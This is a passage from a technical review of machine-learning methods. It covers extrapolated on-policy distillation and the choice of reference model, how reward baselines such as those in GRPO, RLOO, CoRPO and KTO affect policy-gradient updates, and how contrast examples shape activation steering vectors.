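| On-policy distillation, λ = 1.25 | 47.7 | 62.0 |

Extrapolation produced the only merged model that beat both specialists on average. This was not simply because the specialists had stopped training too early. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics specialist only to 46.9, while 50 steps of distillation from that specialist alone, at λ = 1.25, gave 48.0. With more heavily trained specialists, the merged model's lead shrank to 0.6 points in mathematics but grew to 1.3 in code. Training could become unstable at λ = 1.5.

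ExPO, an earlier form of the same idea, works on a model's weights. It takes the difference between the trained and starting weights and adds a multiple of it to the trained weights, with no further training. When there are several specialists, it averages their weights first. It did best on code here but fell below the specialist in mathematics.

The gains from extrapolation did not carry over to another set of teachers. In *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled four models trained with reinforcement learning back into the models they started from. With extrapolation at λ = 1.25, all four students scored below their teachers, and three scored below students trained with plain distillation. For Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning had raised the score from 62.8 to 65.6, but the student scored 59.2 with plain distillation and 48.8 with extrapolation.

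At λ = 1.25 the student did worse than with plain distillation (λ = 1), and at λ = 2 it collapsed. The researchers attribute both results to noise, because each update uses the log-ratio of a single sampled token and extrapolation multiplies the variance of the added term by (λ − 1)². But in their measurements on one of the pairs, total variance was lowest near λ = 1.14. Since the variance is quadratic in λ, it returns to its λ = 1 level only at about 1.28. Noise can therefore explain the collapse at λ = 2, but not the worse result at 1.25.

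The length of training may matter more. Yang and colleagues stopped after 50 steps in this setting and report that too many steps can hurt generalization. Li and colleagues trained for 500 steps, and the runs they tracked at λ = 1.25 and 1.5 peaked by step 150 and then declined. The teachers Li and colleagues used had also improved less over their starting models, by 3 to 16 points compared with about 31 for the mathematics specialist, so the contrast probably held less useful information.

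### The student's starting point or the teacher's ancestor?

When the teacher is larger than the student, developers have two natural references. One is the student before distillation. The other is the teacher's ancestor, meaning the teacher before its reinforcement learning stage. The two rewards are related by

log (π_T / π_student) = log (π_T / π_ancestor) + log (π_ancestor / π_student)

where π_student is the student's starting point. If the teacher is the KL-regularized optimum for some reward, the first term on the right recovers that reward, up to scale and a constant, as the implicit reward does in DPO. The second term is the difference between the two models before that training. Using the student as the reference amplifies both.

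Yang and colleagues prefer the ancestor because the second term may reflect differences in size and knowledge that the student cannot copy. But extrapolation still helped when the student was the reference. With a 30B Qwen3 teacher, it raised a 1.7B student's average mathematics score from 23.1 to 25.4 and a 4B student's from 42.6 to 45.3. Yang and colleagues had no ancestor for that teacher, so they compared the two references using the 4B specialists as teachers and the 1.7B model as the student. The ancestor gave higher averages in both mathematics and code.

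Later results are less clear. *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) ran the same extrapolation method in three settings and measured average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

| Teacher | Student | Reference | Plain distillation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B Base | Ancestor | 27.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B Base | Ancestor | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 8B Base | Student's start | 38.9 | 33.8 |

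Extrapolation helped when the reference was the ancestor and hurt when it was the student's starting point. However, the models differ between rows, and Yang and colleagues saw gains using the same 30B teacher with the student as the reference. Their students had already learned to follow instructions, while the student here was a base model, so it probably differed from the teacher more, and in ways less relevant to mathematics.

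Fang and colleagues compare references more cleanly within their own method, which limits how far each target can move from the teacher. In the first setting, the method scored 45.1 with the student as the only reference, 44.3 with the ancestor, 47.2 with a combination of the two, and 34.2 without any extrapolation. Using either reference alone therefore raised the score by about 10 points, and the two results differed by less than 1 point. Each figure comes from a single run, so it is uncertain which of the two references is better, but the difference between the models before reinforcement learning is evidently useful too.

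Using the teacher's ancestor as the reference model has practical drawbacks. The ancestor may be unavailable, because developers often release only the final model. If it is as large as the teacher, it also takes more computation to score each response than a small student would. The extra calculations in Fang and colleagues' method made each training step take 15% longer than in plain distillation, not counting the time to generate responses.

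A reference from an unrelated model seems to help little. To test this, Li and colleagues extrapolated hidden activations instead of probabilities. They trained the student's activations toward the teacher's activations plus a quarter of the difference between the teacher's and the ancestor's. They then replaced the ancestor with a model that had the same architecture but a different training history, keeping the added step the same size.

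| Direction of the added step | Average score |
|---|---|
| No added step | 54.5 |
| Away from the ancestor | 56.4 |
| Away from the unrelated model | 54.8 |
| Random | 55.0 |

The unrelated model did no better as a reference than a random direction. The differences are small, but the teacher, the student and the step size were the same, so the choice of reference probably explains the ancestor's advantage.

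### Separating the reward from the anchor

In all these methods, a single model defines the reward and serves as the KL anchor. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, use the ancestor for the reward and the student's starting point as the anchor. The optimum is then

π*(y | x) ∝ π_student(y | x) · [π_T(y | x) / π_ancestor(y | x)]^(1/α)

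where α is the strength of the penalty. The student no longer copies the teacher's probabilities, only the change that reinforcement learning made to them.

The new objective lets a weak teacher improve a stronger student. Suppose reinforcement learning raised a small teacher's probability of the right step from 0.3 to 0.6, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. A larger student that already gives that step a probability of 0.8 would fall to 0.6 under plain distillation. With α = 1, the new objective multiplies the student's odds by the same 3.5, which raises its probability to 0.93.

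Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. Their 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 51.3 on a mathematics competition, while the 7-billion-parameter student started at 56.7. Plain distillation lowered the student's score to about 50, and the new objective raised it to 63.1. The reward becomes unreliable when the student writes text to which both the teacher and its ancestor assign low probability, because a ratio of two tiny probabilities can be large without meaning much. This may be why one student scored 45.6 when trained on responses of up to 6,000 tokens, but 48.8 when the limit was 2,000.

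### Amplifying the teacher's mistakes

Extrapolation amplifies anything that the teacher does more often than the reference, including errors. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher to end lists one item early in about 19% of its answers. Before distillation, one student, which also served as the reference, made this mistake 1.3% of the time. Plain distillation raised this to about a fifth, close to the teacher's rate, and extrapolation with λ = 1.4 raised it to nearly half.

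The optimum predicts 43% for these values. It also predicts that the student would stay at 19% if the reference had the same error rate as the teacher, because the error would cancel. A reference that shares the teacher's faults can therefore be safer than one without them.

In practice, an error also has to occur in the student's own writing before extrapolation can amplify it. Students that almost never ended a list early before training did not learn to do so within 42 steps, except in one run at λ = 1.4. For a student that initially ended 0.07% of lists early, the optimum at λ = 1.4 would be a rate of over 70%. But the updates are proportional to the student's own probability of making the error, so training moves toward this optimum very slowly. Some students learned the error during longer training without extrapolation.

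Extrapolation also tends to lengthen answers. In the same study's mathematics test, larger values of λ lowered accuracy when the evaluation cut answers off at 16,000 tokens but raised it when the limit was 32,000. Yang and colleagues used the lower limit, so their results may understate the benefit.

Very small reference probabilities are another danger. If the teacher gives a token a probability of one in a thousand and the reference gives it one in a billion, the optimal student at λ = 1.5 uses that token about half the time. *REOPD* (2026) also identifies such extreme ratios as a weakness of using one λ for every token.

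Fang and colleagues address this by capping the KL divergence between the target and the teacher at every position. A cap of 1 would limit the token in the example to about 22%. Removing the cap lowered their method's score from 47.2 to 43.3. Contrastive decoding, an older technique that changes no weights, has a similar safeguard. It subtracts a weak model's log-probabilities from a strong model's while generating text, but chooses only among tokens to which the strong model already gives a fairly high probability.

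### Making the reference worse on purpose

If the student moves away from the reference, a worse reference might push it further in the right direction. Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DreOPD*, tried this with an image generator. The generator turns noise into an image in steps, and at each step it predicts a velocity v, which tells it how to change the image. The student's target is

v* = v_T + (λ − 1) · (v_T − v_ref)

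Their argument for a worse reference assumes that the models differ only in how strongly they favor a single reward r:

p_ρ(image) ∝ p₀(image) · exp(ρ · r(image)/β)

The starting model p₀ has ρ = 0, the teacher has ρ = 1, and a degraded reference has a negative ρ. Extrapolation then gives the student

ρ = 1 + (λ − 1)(1 − ρ_ref)

At λ = 1.25, using the starting model as the reference gives 1.25, and using a degraded reference with ρ = −1 gives 1.5. Keeping the starting model as the reference and raising λ to 1.5 also gives 1.5. Under this assumption, a larger λ can achieve anything that degrading the reference does.

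Lin and colleagues trained one student by distilling three specialists: one for following instructions about composition, one for rendering text, and one for producing attractive images. They degraded the reference by rounding its outputs or weights to fewer bits, or by adding random noise to its outputs. In the table, higher scores are better.

| Reference | Reference: composition | Reference: text | Student: composition | Student: text |
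|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not degraded | 0.253 | 0.138 | 0.967 | 0.928 |
| Outputs rounded to 8 bits | 0.250 | 0.133 | 0.968 | 0.936 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.959 | 0.920 |
| Slight noise in outputs | 0.231 | 0.136 | 0.959 | 0.923 |

All four students beat the composition specialist's score of 0.947, but only the students with the ordinary reference and the 8-bit outputs beat the text specialist's 0.924. Most of the gain in composition came from extrapolation with the ordinary reference. Rounding the outputs to 8 bits added 0.001 for composition and 0.008 for text. The ordinary reference was already weak because Lin and colleagues turned off a standard technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely. With that technique, the same model scores 0.627 for composition.

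Rounding the weights to 4 bits nearly destroyed the reference's abilities. If it had only lowered ρ, it should have strengthened extrapolation the most. Instead, the student scored lower on both measures than with the ordinary reference. Writing the degraded reference's velocity as v₀ + e, where v₀ is the ordinary reference's velocity and e is the damage, shows why:

v* = v_T + (λ − 1) · (v_T − v₀) − (λ − 1) · e

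At λ = 1.25, the student learns to do the opposite of a quarter of the damage. This helps only if the damage moves outputs away from good images. There is no particular reason to expect that of rounding errors, and even the mild 8-bit version did not make the reference uniformly worse, since it slightly raised three scores that predict human preference.

The result with added noise casts doubt on the gain from 8-bit rounding. If the noise averages to zero and is independent at each step, it doesn't change the target that the student learns on average. The student's scores still fell by 0.008 and 0.005, either because the noise made training less precise or because scores vary that much between runs. The gain from 8-bit rounding is no larger than these drops.

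## Does the reward baseline change what reinforcement learning learns?

Reinforcement learning compares each response's reward with a *reward baseline*, usually an estimate of how well the model does on the prompt. The difference is the *advantage*. Training makes responses with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. Under a simple condition, the choice of reward baseline does not affect the average update, unlike the choice of reference policy in DPO or distillation.

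### Why the baseline cancels

Leaving aside the KL penalty, the policy's average reward on a prompt x is

J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y)

Only π depends on the model's parameters, and ∇π = π · ∇log π, so

∇J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) = E_π[r · ∇log π]

This is the *policy gradient*, which training estimates from sampled responses. The vector ∇log π(y | x) points in the direction that makes response y more likely, and the reward determines how far to move.

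Now subtract a baseline b from the reward. If b does not depend on which response the policy sampled, its contribution to the average is

E_π[b · ∇log π] = b · Σ ∇π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The baseline therefore changes only the variance, which measures how much the updates differ from sample to sample.

Suppose two responses are equally likely and earn rewards of 101 and 100. If the only parameter is the log-odds of the better response, ∇log π is 0.5 for that response and −0.5 for the other. Without a baseline, each sample gives an update of either +50.5 or −50, averaging 0.25. With a baseline of 100.5, every update is 0.25.

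### Three baselines and one group of rewards

One common baseline is a learned *value function*, a second network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the text so far. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) notes that prediction errors make the gradient noisier but do not bias it, as long as the network's input includes nothing that the current token could have influenced. The network is typically a copy of the language model, so training and running it takes a lot of compute.

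GRPO needs no second network, because its baseline is the mean reward of a group of K responses. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses the mean reward of the other K − 1 responses.

RLOO satisfies the condition in the proof, because the other responses are independent of the one it scores. GRPO does not, because each response's own reward is part of the mean. But if b_i is the leave-one-out mean, the group mean is (r_i + (K − 1) · b_i)/K, and so

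r_i − group mean = (K − 1)/K · (r_i − b_i)

The two advantages differ only by a constant factor, which a slightly higher learning rate can offset. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives the same factor for right-or-wrong rewards.

The table shows all three baselines applied to four responses with rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, assuming that the value function predicts 0.2. The last two columns show each advantage divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, 0.087, as in the original form of GRPO.

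| Baseline | Advantage at reward 0.1 | Advantage at reward 0.3 | Divided, reward 0.1 | Divided, reward 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | −0.10 | +0.10 | −1.15 | +1.15 |
| Group mean (GRPO) | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Leave-one-out mean (RLOO) | −0.07 | +0.20 | −0.77 | +2.31 |

### Dividing by the standard deviation

The proof covers subtracting a baseline but not dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. After this division, a group with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 has the same advantages as the group in the table, even though its rewards are five times as far apart.

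Let p be the probability that the policy answers a problem correctly. With right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, the division makes training maximize 2 · arcsin √p instead of p. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) both derive this result. A small improvement in p then has a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a problem the model solves half the time and 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time.

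The new objective still increases with p, and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that this also holds for finite groups. So the best policy for a single problem stays the same, but the division changes how training trades off problems that share parameters.

Bay and Yearick measured the shift using the success rates of Llama 3.1 8B on about 216,000 mathematics problems. With large groups, the division raises the share of the gradient that comes from very easy and very hard problems (those solved more than 90% or less than 10% of the time) from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

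In that simulation, the success rate on the hardest quarter of problems reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. However, each simulated problem had its own parameter, so favoring the hard problems could not harm the others. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the division.

### Groups that give no gradient

A group gives no gradient when all K responses earn the same reward. For right-or-wrong rewards this happens with probability

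p^K + (1 − p)^K

Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of the problems would give no gradient with groups of eight, and 17% would give none even with groups of 64. Llama either always or never solved about 11% of the problems, so larger groups would not help with those.

Groups in which every answer gets the same reward waste computation, but they do not bias the gradient. With K answers per group, the gradient estimate averages (K − 1)/K times the true gradient, and that average already includes these groups as zeros. DAPO, another variant, discards them and samples more. If the replacements come from new prompts, the prompts' relative weights stay the same. Resampling the same prompt until its answers get different rewards would change those weights. For example, if the model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight answers will include both correct and incorrect ones about 34% of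 the time, so the problem's weight would roughly triple.

### Is the group mean biased?

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare GRPO's advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, with the true advantage r − p. They consider only groups with both right and wrong answers, where the estimated advantage is on average too low when p is below 1/2, exact at 1/2 and too high above it. They conclude that GRPO learns too little from hard prompts and too much from easy ones.

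They also state that the bias disappears when all groups are included. For example, with p = 0.1 and K = 8, the average group mean is 0.176 in mixed groups, well above 0.1, but 43% of groups are not mixed.

| Answer | True advantage | Average in mixed groups | Average in all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Wrong | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.09 |

Averaged over all groups, both advantages are 7/8 of their true values, the same factor of (K − 1)/K as before. Wrong answers look over-penalized in mixed groups only because an average over those groups leaves out the groups where wrong answers receive no penalty. This factor is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't favor easy prompts over hard ones.

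Yang and colleagues propose a correction, HA-DW, that compares each group's accuracy with a running average across batches. For harder-than-usual prompts, it enlarges the advantages of right answers and shrinks those of wrong ones. For easier prompts, it does the reverse. For example, if the running average is 50%, two of eight answers are right and the method's scaling constant is 1, the advantage of a right answer goes from 0.75 to 0.96 and that of a wrong one from −0.25 to −0.19. HA-DW changes the objective because it multiplies each advantage by a factor that depends on the response's own reward.

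HA-DW raised GRPO's average mathematics score from 46.5 to 48.7 on Qwen3-4B-Base, from 49.6 to 52.5 on Qwen3-8B-Base and from 25.7 to 27.1 on Llama 3.2 3B. It also raised averages for two other group-based methods and for code. On one mathematics benchmark, the 4B model's gain came from hard problems, where accuracy rose by 3.4 points. These results suggest that extra weight on hard problems helps, but they are not evidence that the group mean had given those problems too little weight.

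### Positive advantages for wrong answers

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and any reward below 0.5 means a wrong answer. All four are wrong, yet GRPO gives the last one an advantage of +0.15 because its reward is above the group mean of 0.15. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CoRPO* that this reinforces failure. They trained models to judge which of two solutions was correct. In one case, the model preferred the wrong solution and earned −1, but the group mean was −1.125, so the response's advantage was +0.125. In one early training batch, 18% of responses were failures with positive advantages.

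CoRPO never lets the baseline fall below the lowest reward for an acceptable answer, c:

b = max(c, group mean)

With c = 0.5, the four advantages become −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.2. The proof implies that the average update hardly changes, even though the advantages look very different. The table shows the update to the log-odds of the better wrong answer when the policy gives that answer 25% of the time and the worse one 75% of the time.

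| Fixed baseline | After sampling the better one | After sampling the worse one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | +0.1125 | +0.0125 | +0.0375 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | +0.10 | +0.0375 |

Both baselines make the better wrong answer more likely relative to the worse one, because penalizing the worse answer more has the same effect on their relative likelihood as rewarding the better one. CoRPO's baseline follows the group mean when that mean is above c, but a change in one response's reward moves the mean by only 1/K as much. On average, CoRPO therefore preserves at least (K − 1)/K of every difference in reward. A developer who considers all wrong answers equally bad should give them equal rewards.

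Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either coding or mathematics and tested it on both. The table shows average accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 |

CoRPO did worse in the subject it trained on and better in the other, though the last gain is tiny.

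The proof doesn't rule out such differences, because it covers only the average of a single update. Each update changes the policy that produces the next samples, so an unlucky early sample can affect all later updates. With a low baseline, most sampled responses become more likely, whatever their quality, and the policy then samples them more often. A high baseline makes most sampled responses less likely, which leaves more probability for other responses.

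*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) demonstrates this effect on small problems by comparing higher and lower baselines with the same variance. Every run with the higher baseline reached the best policy, though sometimes slowly, while the lower baseline produced qualitatively different learning curves. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) discusses earlier evidence that this restraint may matter more than lower variance. The restraint could explain why CoRPO learned hard coding problems more slowly at first and transferred slightly better, but Garg and colleagues did not isolate this cause.

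### Tasks with several steps

GRPO's group mean estimates the expected reward at the start of a response, but GRPO uses it as the baseline for every token. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, argue that in tasks with a reward at each step, this introduces a bias that grows with the number of steps. By a late step, the total reward includes rewards from earlier steps, which the current action could not have affected, and the expected future reward has changed since the start.

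The proof suggests that this adds variance instead. Suppose the policy has already earned 5 points and now chooses between two equally likely actions, one earning 1 point and the other 0. The policy earns only 2.5 points on average by this stage, so the baseline set at the start is 3. The two actions then have advantages of +3 and +2, and the average update to the log-odds of the better action is 0.25 · (3 − 2) = 0.25. A baseline of 5.5, the expected total at this step, gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 and the same average update. The past points and the starting baseline are fixed before the action, so they cancel out of the average.

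The extra noise can still do harm in long tasks, and larger groups don't help much. For a problem that the model solves half the time, Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that increasing the group from 8 to 16 responses reduces the typical error of the leave-one-out baseline only from 0.19 to 0.13.

One proposed baseline is a *privileged value function*, which also sees information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer or the other responses in the group. Using this baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged because the current response cannot influence that extra information. The value function must not see the current response's later tokens or final reward.

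In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, training with the privileged value function led to more reward than training with an ordinary one in all four settings, and more than using the group mean in all three settings that included that comparison. The largest gain over the ordinary value function was on Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell at a time and the value function had access to the solved grid. Since the method changes only the variance, these gains show how much noise alone can slow learning. The comparison with the group mean is less even because a value function requires extra computation.

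A second method, TETHER, mixes the two kinds of baseline:

b = (1 − ρ) · leave-one-out mean + ρ · value function's prediction

TETHER starts at ρ = 0 and fits ρ to the rewards from earlier batches, because using the current batch would make the baseline depend on the response it scores. TETHER beat the group mean on two of four tasks, matched it on one and did worse on Sudoku.

### Separate baselines for different strategies

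Responses to one prompt may follow different strategies with different success rates. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, had the model propose strategies for each mathematics problem, selected four and sampled eight responses with each. They then shifted the baseline for each strategy:

b = group mean + λ · (strategy mean − group mean)

A positive λ moves the baseline toward the mean reward of responses that used the same strategy, while a negative λ moves it away, giving extra credit to every response whose strategy did well. If a strategy's mean reward is 0.75 and the group mean is 0.5, the baseline is 0.575 at λ = 0.3 and 0.425 at λ = −0.3.

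The table shows averages over four competition benchmarks. The first number is accuracy on a single attempt, and the second is the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training | Qwen3-8B-Base | Olmo3-7B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without strategies | 23.5 / 52.0 | 31.2 / 57.5 |
| Strategies, λ = 0 | 22.3 / 50.0 | 29.0 / 55.3 |
| Strategies, λ = 0.3 | 22.9 / 51.2 | 28.8 / 56.7 |
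| Strategies, λ = −0.3 | 23.3 / 53.7 | 29.2 / 57.9 |

Both shifts raised the 16-attempt score relative to λ = 0, although they move credit in opposite directions. Sampling by strategy had already lowered the scores, so the shifted versions beat ordinary GRPO only slightly at 16 attempts and not at all on single attempts.

The proof makes these gains hard to attribute to a better objective. Once the strategy is part of the prompt, a response affects its own baseline only through its reward. Before division by the standard deviation, the average gradient is 97% of the true one at λ = 0, 94% at λ = 0.3 and nearly 100% at λ = −0.3. Lower variance does not explain the best result either, because a negative λ moves the baseline away from the strategy's expected reward. When Zhou and colleagues assigned the shifts to the wrong strategies, Qwen's 16-attempt score fell to about 48 in both directions,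 below the score with no shift. The pairing of shift and strategy therefore matters, but the reason is unclear.

### When rewards depend on the other responses

The group baseline does change the objective when one response can affect the rewards of others. This happens when developers reward diversity to counter the narrowing that training can cause even among equally good answers. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that the average update then weights each response by

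own(y) + α · others(y)

where own(y) is the response's expected reward and others(y) is the total reward that the rest of the group can expect when y is present. The true gradient of the group's reward has α = 1, and training without a group baseline has α = 0. GRPO and RLOO have α = −1/(K − 1), so they penalize a response for raising the rewards of the others.

With two samples, a diversity bonus can disappear completely. Suppose two answers each have a quality of 0.8, and each earns 2.4 if they differ but only 0.8 if they are the same. Their rewards are equal in both cases, so their advantages are zero. For bonuses based on pairs of responses, GRPO keeps a third of the correct weight with four samples and three sevenths with eight, and the fraction stays below half for any number of samples.

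To correct this, Team-GRPO sets α to 1. For groups of more than two, the advantage is

A_i = R(group) − K/(K − 1) · R(group without response i)

where R is the total reward of a set of responses. With two samples, the method instead subtracts an estimate of the total from the pair's combined reward.

Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions with the same distribution of opinions as the people of a given country. The table shows the squared error on new questions, which was 0.197 before training.

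| Training | Two samples per question | Eight samples per question |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.179 |
| No group baseline | 0.131 | Same average update |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.077 |

With two samples, GRPO settled on the majority answer and ended up further from human opinion than the untrained model, as the theory had predicted. In open-ended writing with two samples, the number of distinct answers out of ten fell from 4.33 to 2.65 with GRPO but rose to 4.56 with Team-GRPO. GRPO's individual answers scored slightly higher (9.04 against 8.51), so developers who care only about single answers may not want Team-GRPO's correction.

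### KTO's reference point

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single responses labeled good or bad, so it has no rejected response or group of responses to compare each one with. Instead, it compares ℓ, the log-ratio of policy to reference probability that DPO also uses, with a reference point z, an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Training maximizes σ(β(ℓ − z)) for good responses and σ(β(z − ℓ)) for bad ones, and developers can weight the two classes differently. To estimate z, KTO usually pairs prompts with responses to other prompts in the batch, averages the log-ratios of these pairs, and sets the average to zero if it is negative.

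The proof does not apply to z, because KTO subtracts it inside the nonlinear function σ. Training treats z as a constant, so the gradient for a good response is

β · σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)) · ∇log π(y | x), where u = β(ℓ − z)

The gradient for a bad response is the same with a minus sign. Moving z therefore changes the factor σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)), which peaks at 0.25 when ℓ equals z, but never reverses an update. The table shows this factor at β = 0.1.

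| Log-ratio ℓ | z = 0 | z = 20 | z = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.105 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 |

Raising z from 0 to 20 cuts the weight of a response at ℓ = −20 to about a sixth and more than doubles the weight of one at ℓ = 20. Among good responses, a high z gives little weight to those that the policy has made less likely. This limits the damage from wrong labels but also slows learning from hard examples. Among bad responses, a high z concentrates training on those that the policy has made more likely.

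If people disagree about a response and a share q of them label it good, the average objective with equal class weights is

(1 − q) + (2q − 1) · σ(β(ℓ − z))

This increases with ℓ whenever q is above one half, whatever z is. If the policy could adjust each response freely, z would affect only the speed of learning. In a real model, responses share parameters and compete for probability, so the weights that z sets can also affect which responses end up more likely.

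## What do the contrast examples put into a steering vector?

A steering vector is typically the average activation on one set of examples minus the average on a set of negative examples. The negative examples are the baseline, so changing them changes the vector, and no later training corrects it. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a reward baseline usually drops out of the average update.

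### Four ways to build a vector

Activation addition needs only two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues use one that has the wanted property, such as "Love", and one that lacks it, such as "Hate". They pad the prompts to the same number of tokens, run the model on each, and record the activations at one layer. They then subtract the second prompt's activations from the first's, multiply the difference by a chosen strength, and add the result to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer. For a vector about weddings, the baseline was a blank space. With this vector added at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2 XL's continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

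A single pair also contributes every accidental difference between its two prompts. Contrastive activation addition, introduced by Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averages over hundreds of pairs. Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question, followed first by the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and then by the letter of the opposite answer. With N pairs, and h as the activation at the letter, the vector is

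v = (1/N) · Σ [h(question, positive letter) − h(question, negative letter)]

Representation engineering, a broader family of techniques for reading and controlling activations, often uses the same differences but takes their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most.

Mean-centering needs no paired examples. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) average the activations on texts that show the behavior and subtract the average on a sample of general training text.

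| Method | Target | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | One prompt | One opposite or blank prompt |
| Contrastive activation addition | Answers that show the behavior | Opposite answers to the same questions |
| First principal component | Answers that show the behavior | Opposite answers, but only the direction of greatest variation counts |
| Mean-centering | Texts that show the behavior | General text |

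### Opposite, neutral or general text

Activations share a large component whatever the text is about. Suppose this component has length 10, and fantasy and sports stories each add a component of length 1, at right angles to the shared one and to each other. The average activations for the two genres then have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Jorgensen and colleagues saw this effect in GPT-2 XL. Without a baseline, the fantasy, science-fiction and sports vectors had the same five closest words, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted a baseline, the average activation over general text, the fantasy vector's closest words were "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

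Any reasonable baseline removes the common component. The baselines differ in what else they leave behind.

An opposite baseline keeps the subject and format of the two sides alike, but the vector also suppresses whatever is specific to the negative examples. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) broke down activations from 340 pairs about corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features that people can often interpret. Of the features active on either side, 51.2% were stronger on the negative side, so subtracting that side gives them negative weights in the vector.

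Using opposites as contrast examples also suits only some goals. A vector from negative to positive sentiment pushes text toward praise, which doesn't help a developer who wants stronger opinions of either kind. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) reports that, in a sentiment test on Gemma 2 2B, the vector toward the negative pole had a win ratio of 0.72 on negative prompts but 0.21 on positive ones.

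A neutral baseline doesn't require an opposite, which many topics and styles lack. However, the steering vector then includes everything that separates the target examples from neutral text. For example, the vectors for Kantian and utilitarian ethics mostly shared the general idea of applying a framework.

General text is an even broader baseline. Fantasy stories differ from it both in being about magic and in being stories, so a steering vector made by subtracting the average over general text would contain both differences. Subtracting the average over several genres of story instead would remove the features that stories share and leave more of what is specific to fantasy.

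### How a confound enters the mean

A mean difference adds up every average difference between the two sets:

v = c + d₁u₁ + d₂u₂ + … + noise

Here c is the intended shift, each u is the direction of some other feature, and each d is how much more of that feature the positive examples have on average. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the noise but doesn't reduce the d terms, so a large dataset can give a precise estimate of the wrong direction.

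If an activation space has one dimension for the concept and one for the topic, and the positive examples are 1 unit higher than the negative examples on the concept and 2 units higher on the topic, the steering vector is (1, 2). Its cosine similarity is 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the concept and about 0.89 with the topic. At length 1, it therefore moves activations by only 0.45 along the concept. If the developer increases the strength until activations move by 1 along the concept, they also move by 2 along the topic.

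A shift of that size can occur even if some positive examples are about other topics. For example, if the activations differ by 3 units between examples about a topic and examples that aren't, and 90% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones are about that topic, the topic shift is (0.9 − 0.2) × 3 = 2.1 units.

Probes trained on the same pairs can pick up the same confounds.

### Why a principal component can miss the concept

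If half of the pairs differ by (1, 3) and the other half by (1, −3), the topic differences cancel in the mean, leaving only the concept shift, (1, 0). Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first, which removes the concept shift because it is the same in every pair. The remaining differences are (0, 3) and (0, −3), so the first component is (0, 1), at right angles to the concept.

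Im and Li found nearly this situation in real activations for corrigibility, where the positive and negative examples differed along a direction almost perpendicular to the principal component. They compared the methods on seven behaviors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, steering at the same layer each time. The mean difference had the highest accuracy on all seven. It reached 90% for corrigibility and 80% for self-awareness, while the principal component of the differences reached 68% and 32%.

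Subtracting the mean seems to matter a great deal. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* includes a version that subtracts the average negative activation from the positive activations and does not center the results again. On personality traits and emotions, this version scored only 0.5 to 6.4 points out of 100 below the mean difference across three models. The tasks differ from Im and Li's, so the comparison is indirect, but the result agrees with the algebra. Without centering, a consistent shift can dominate the component if the shift is larger than the spread around it.

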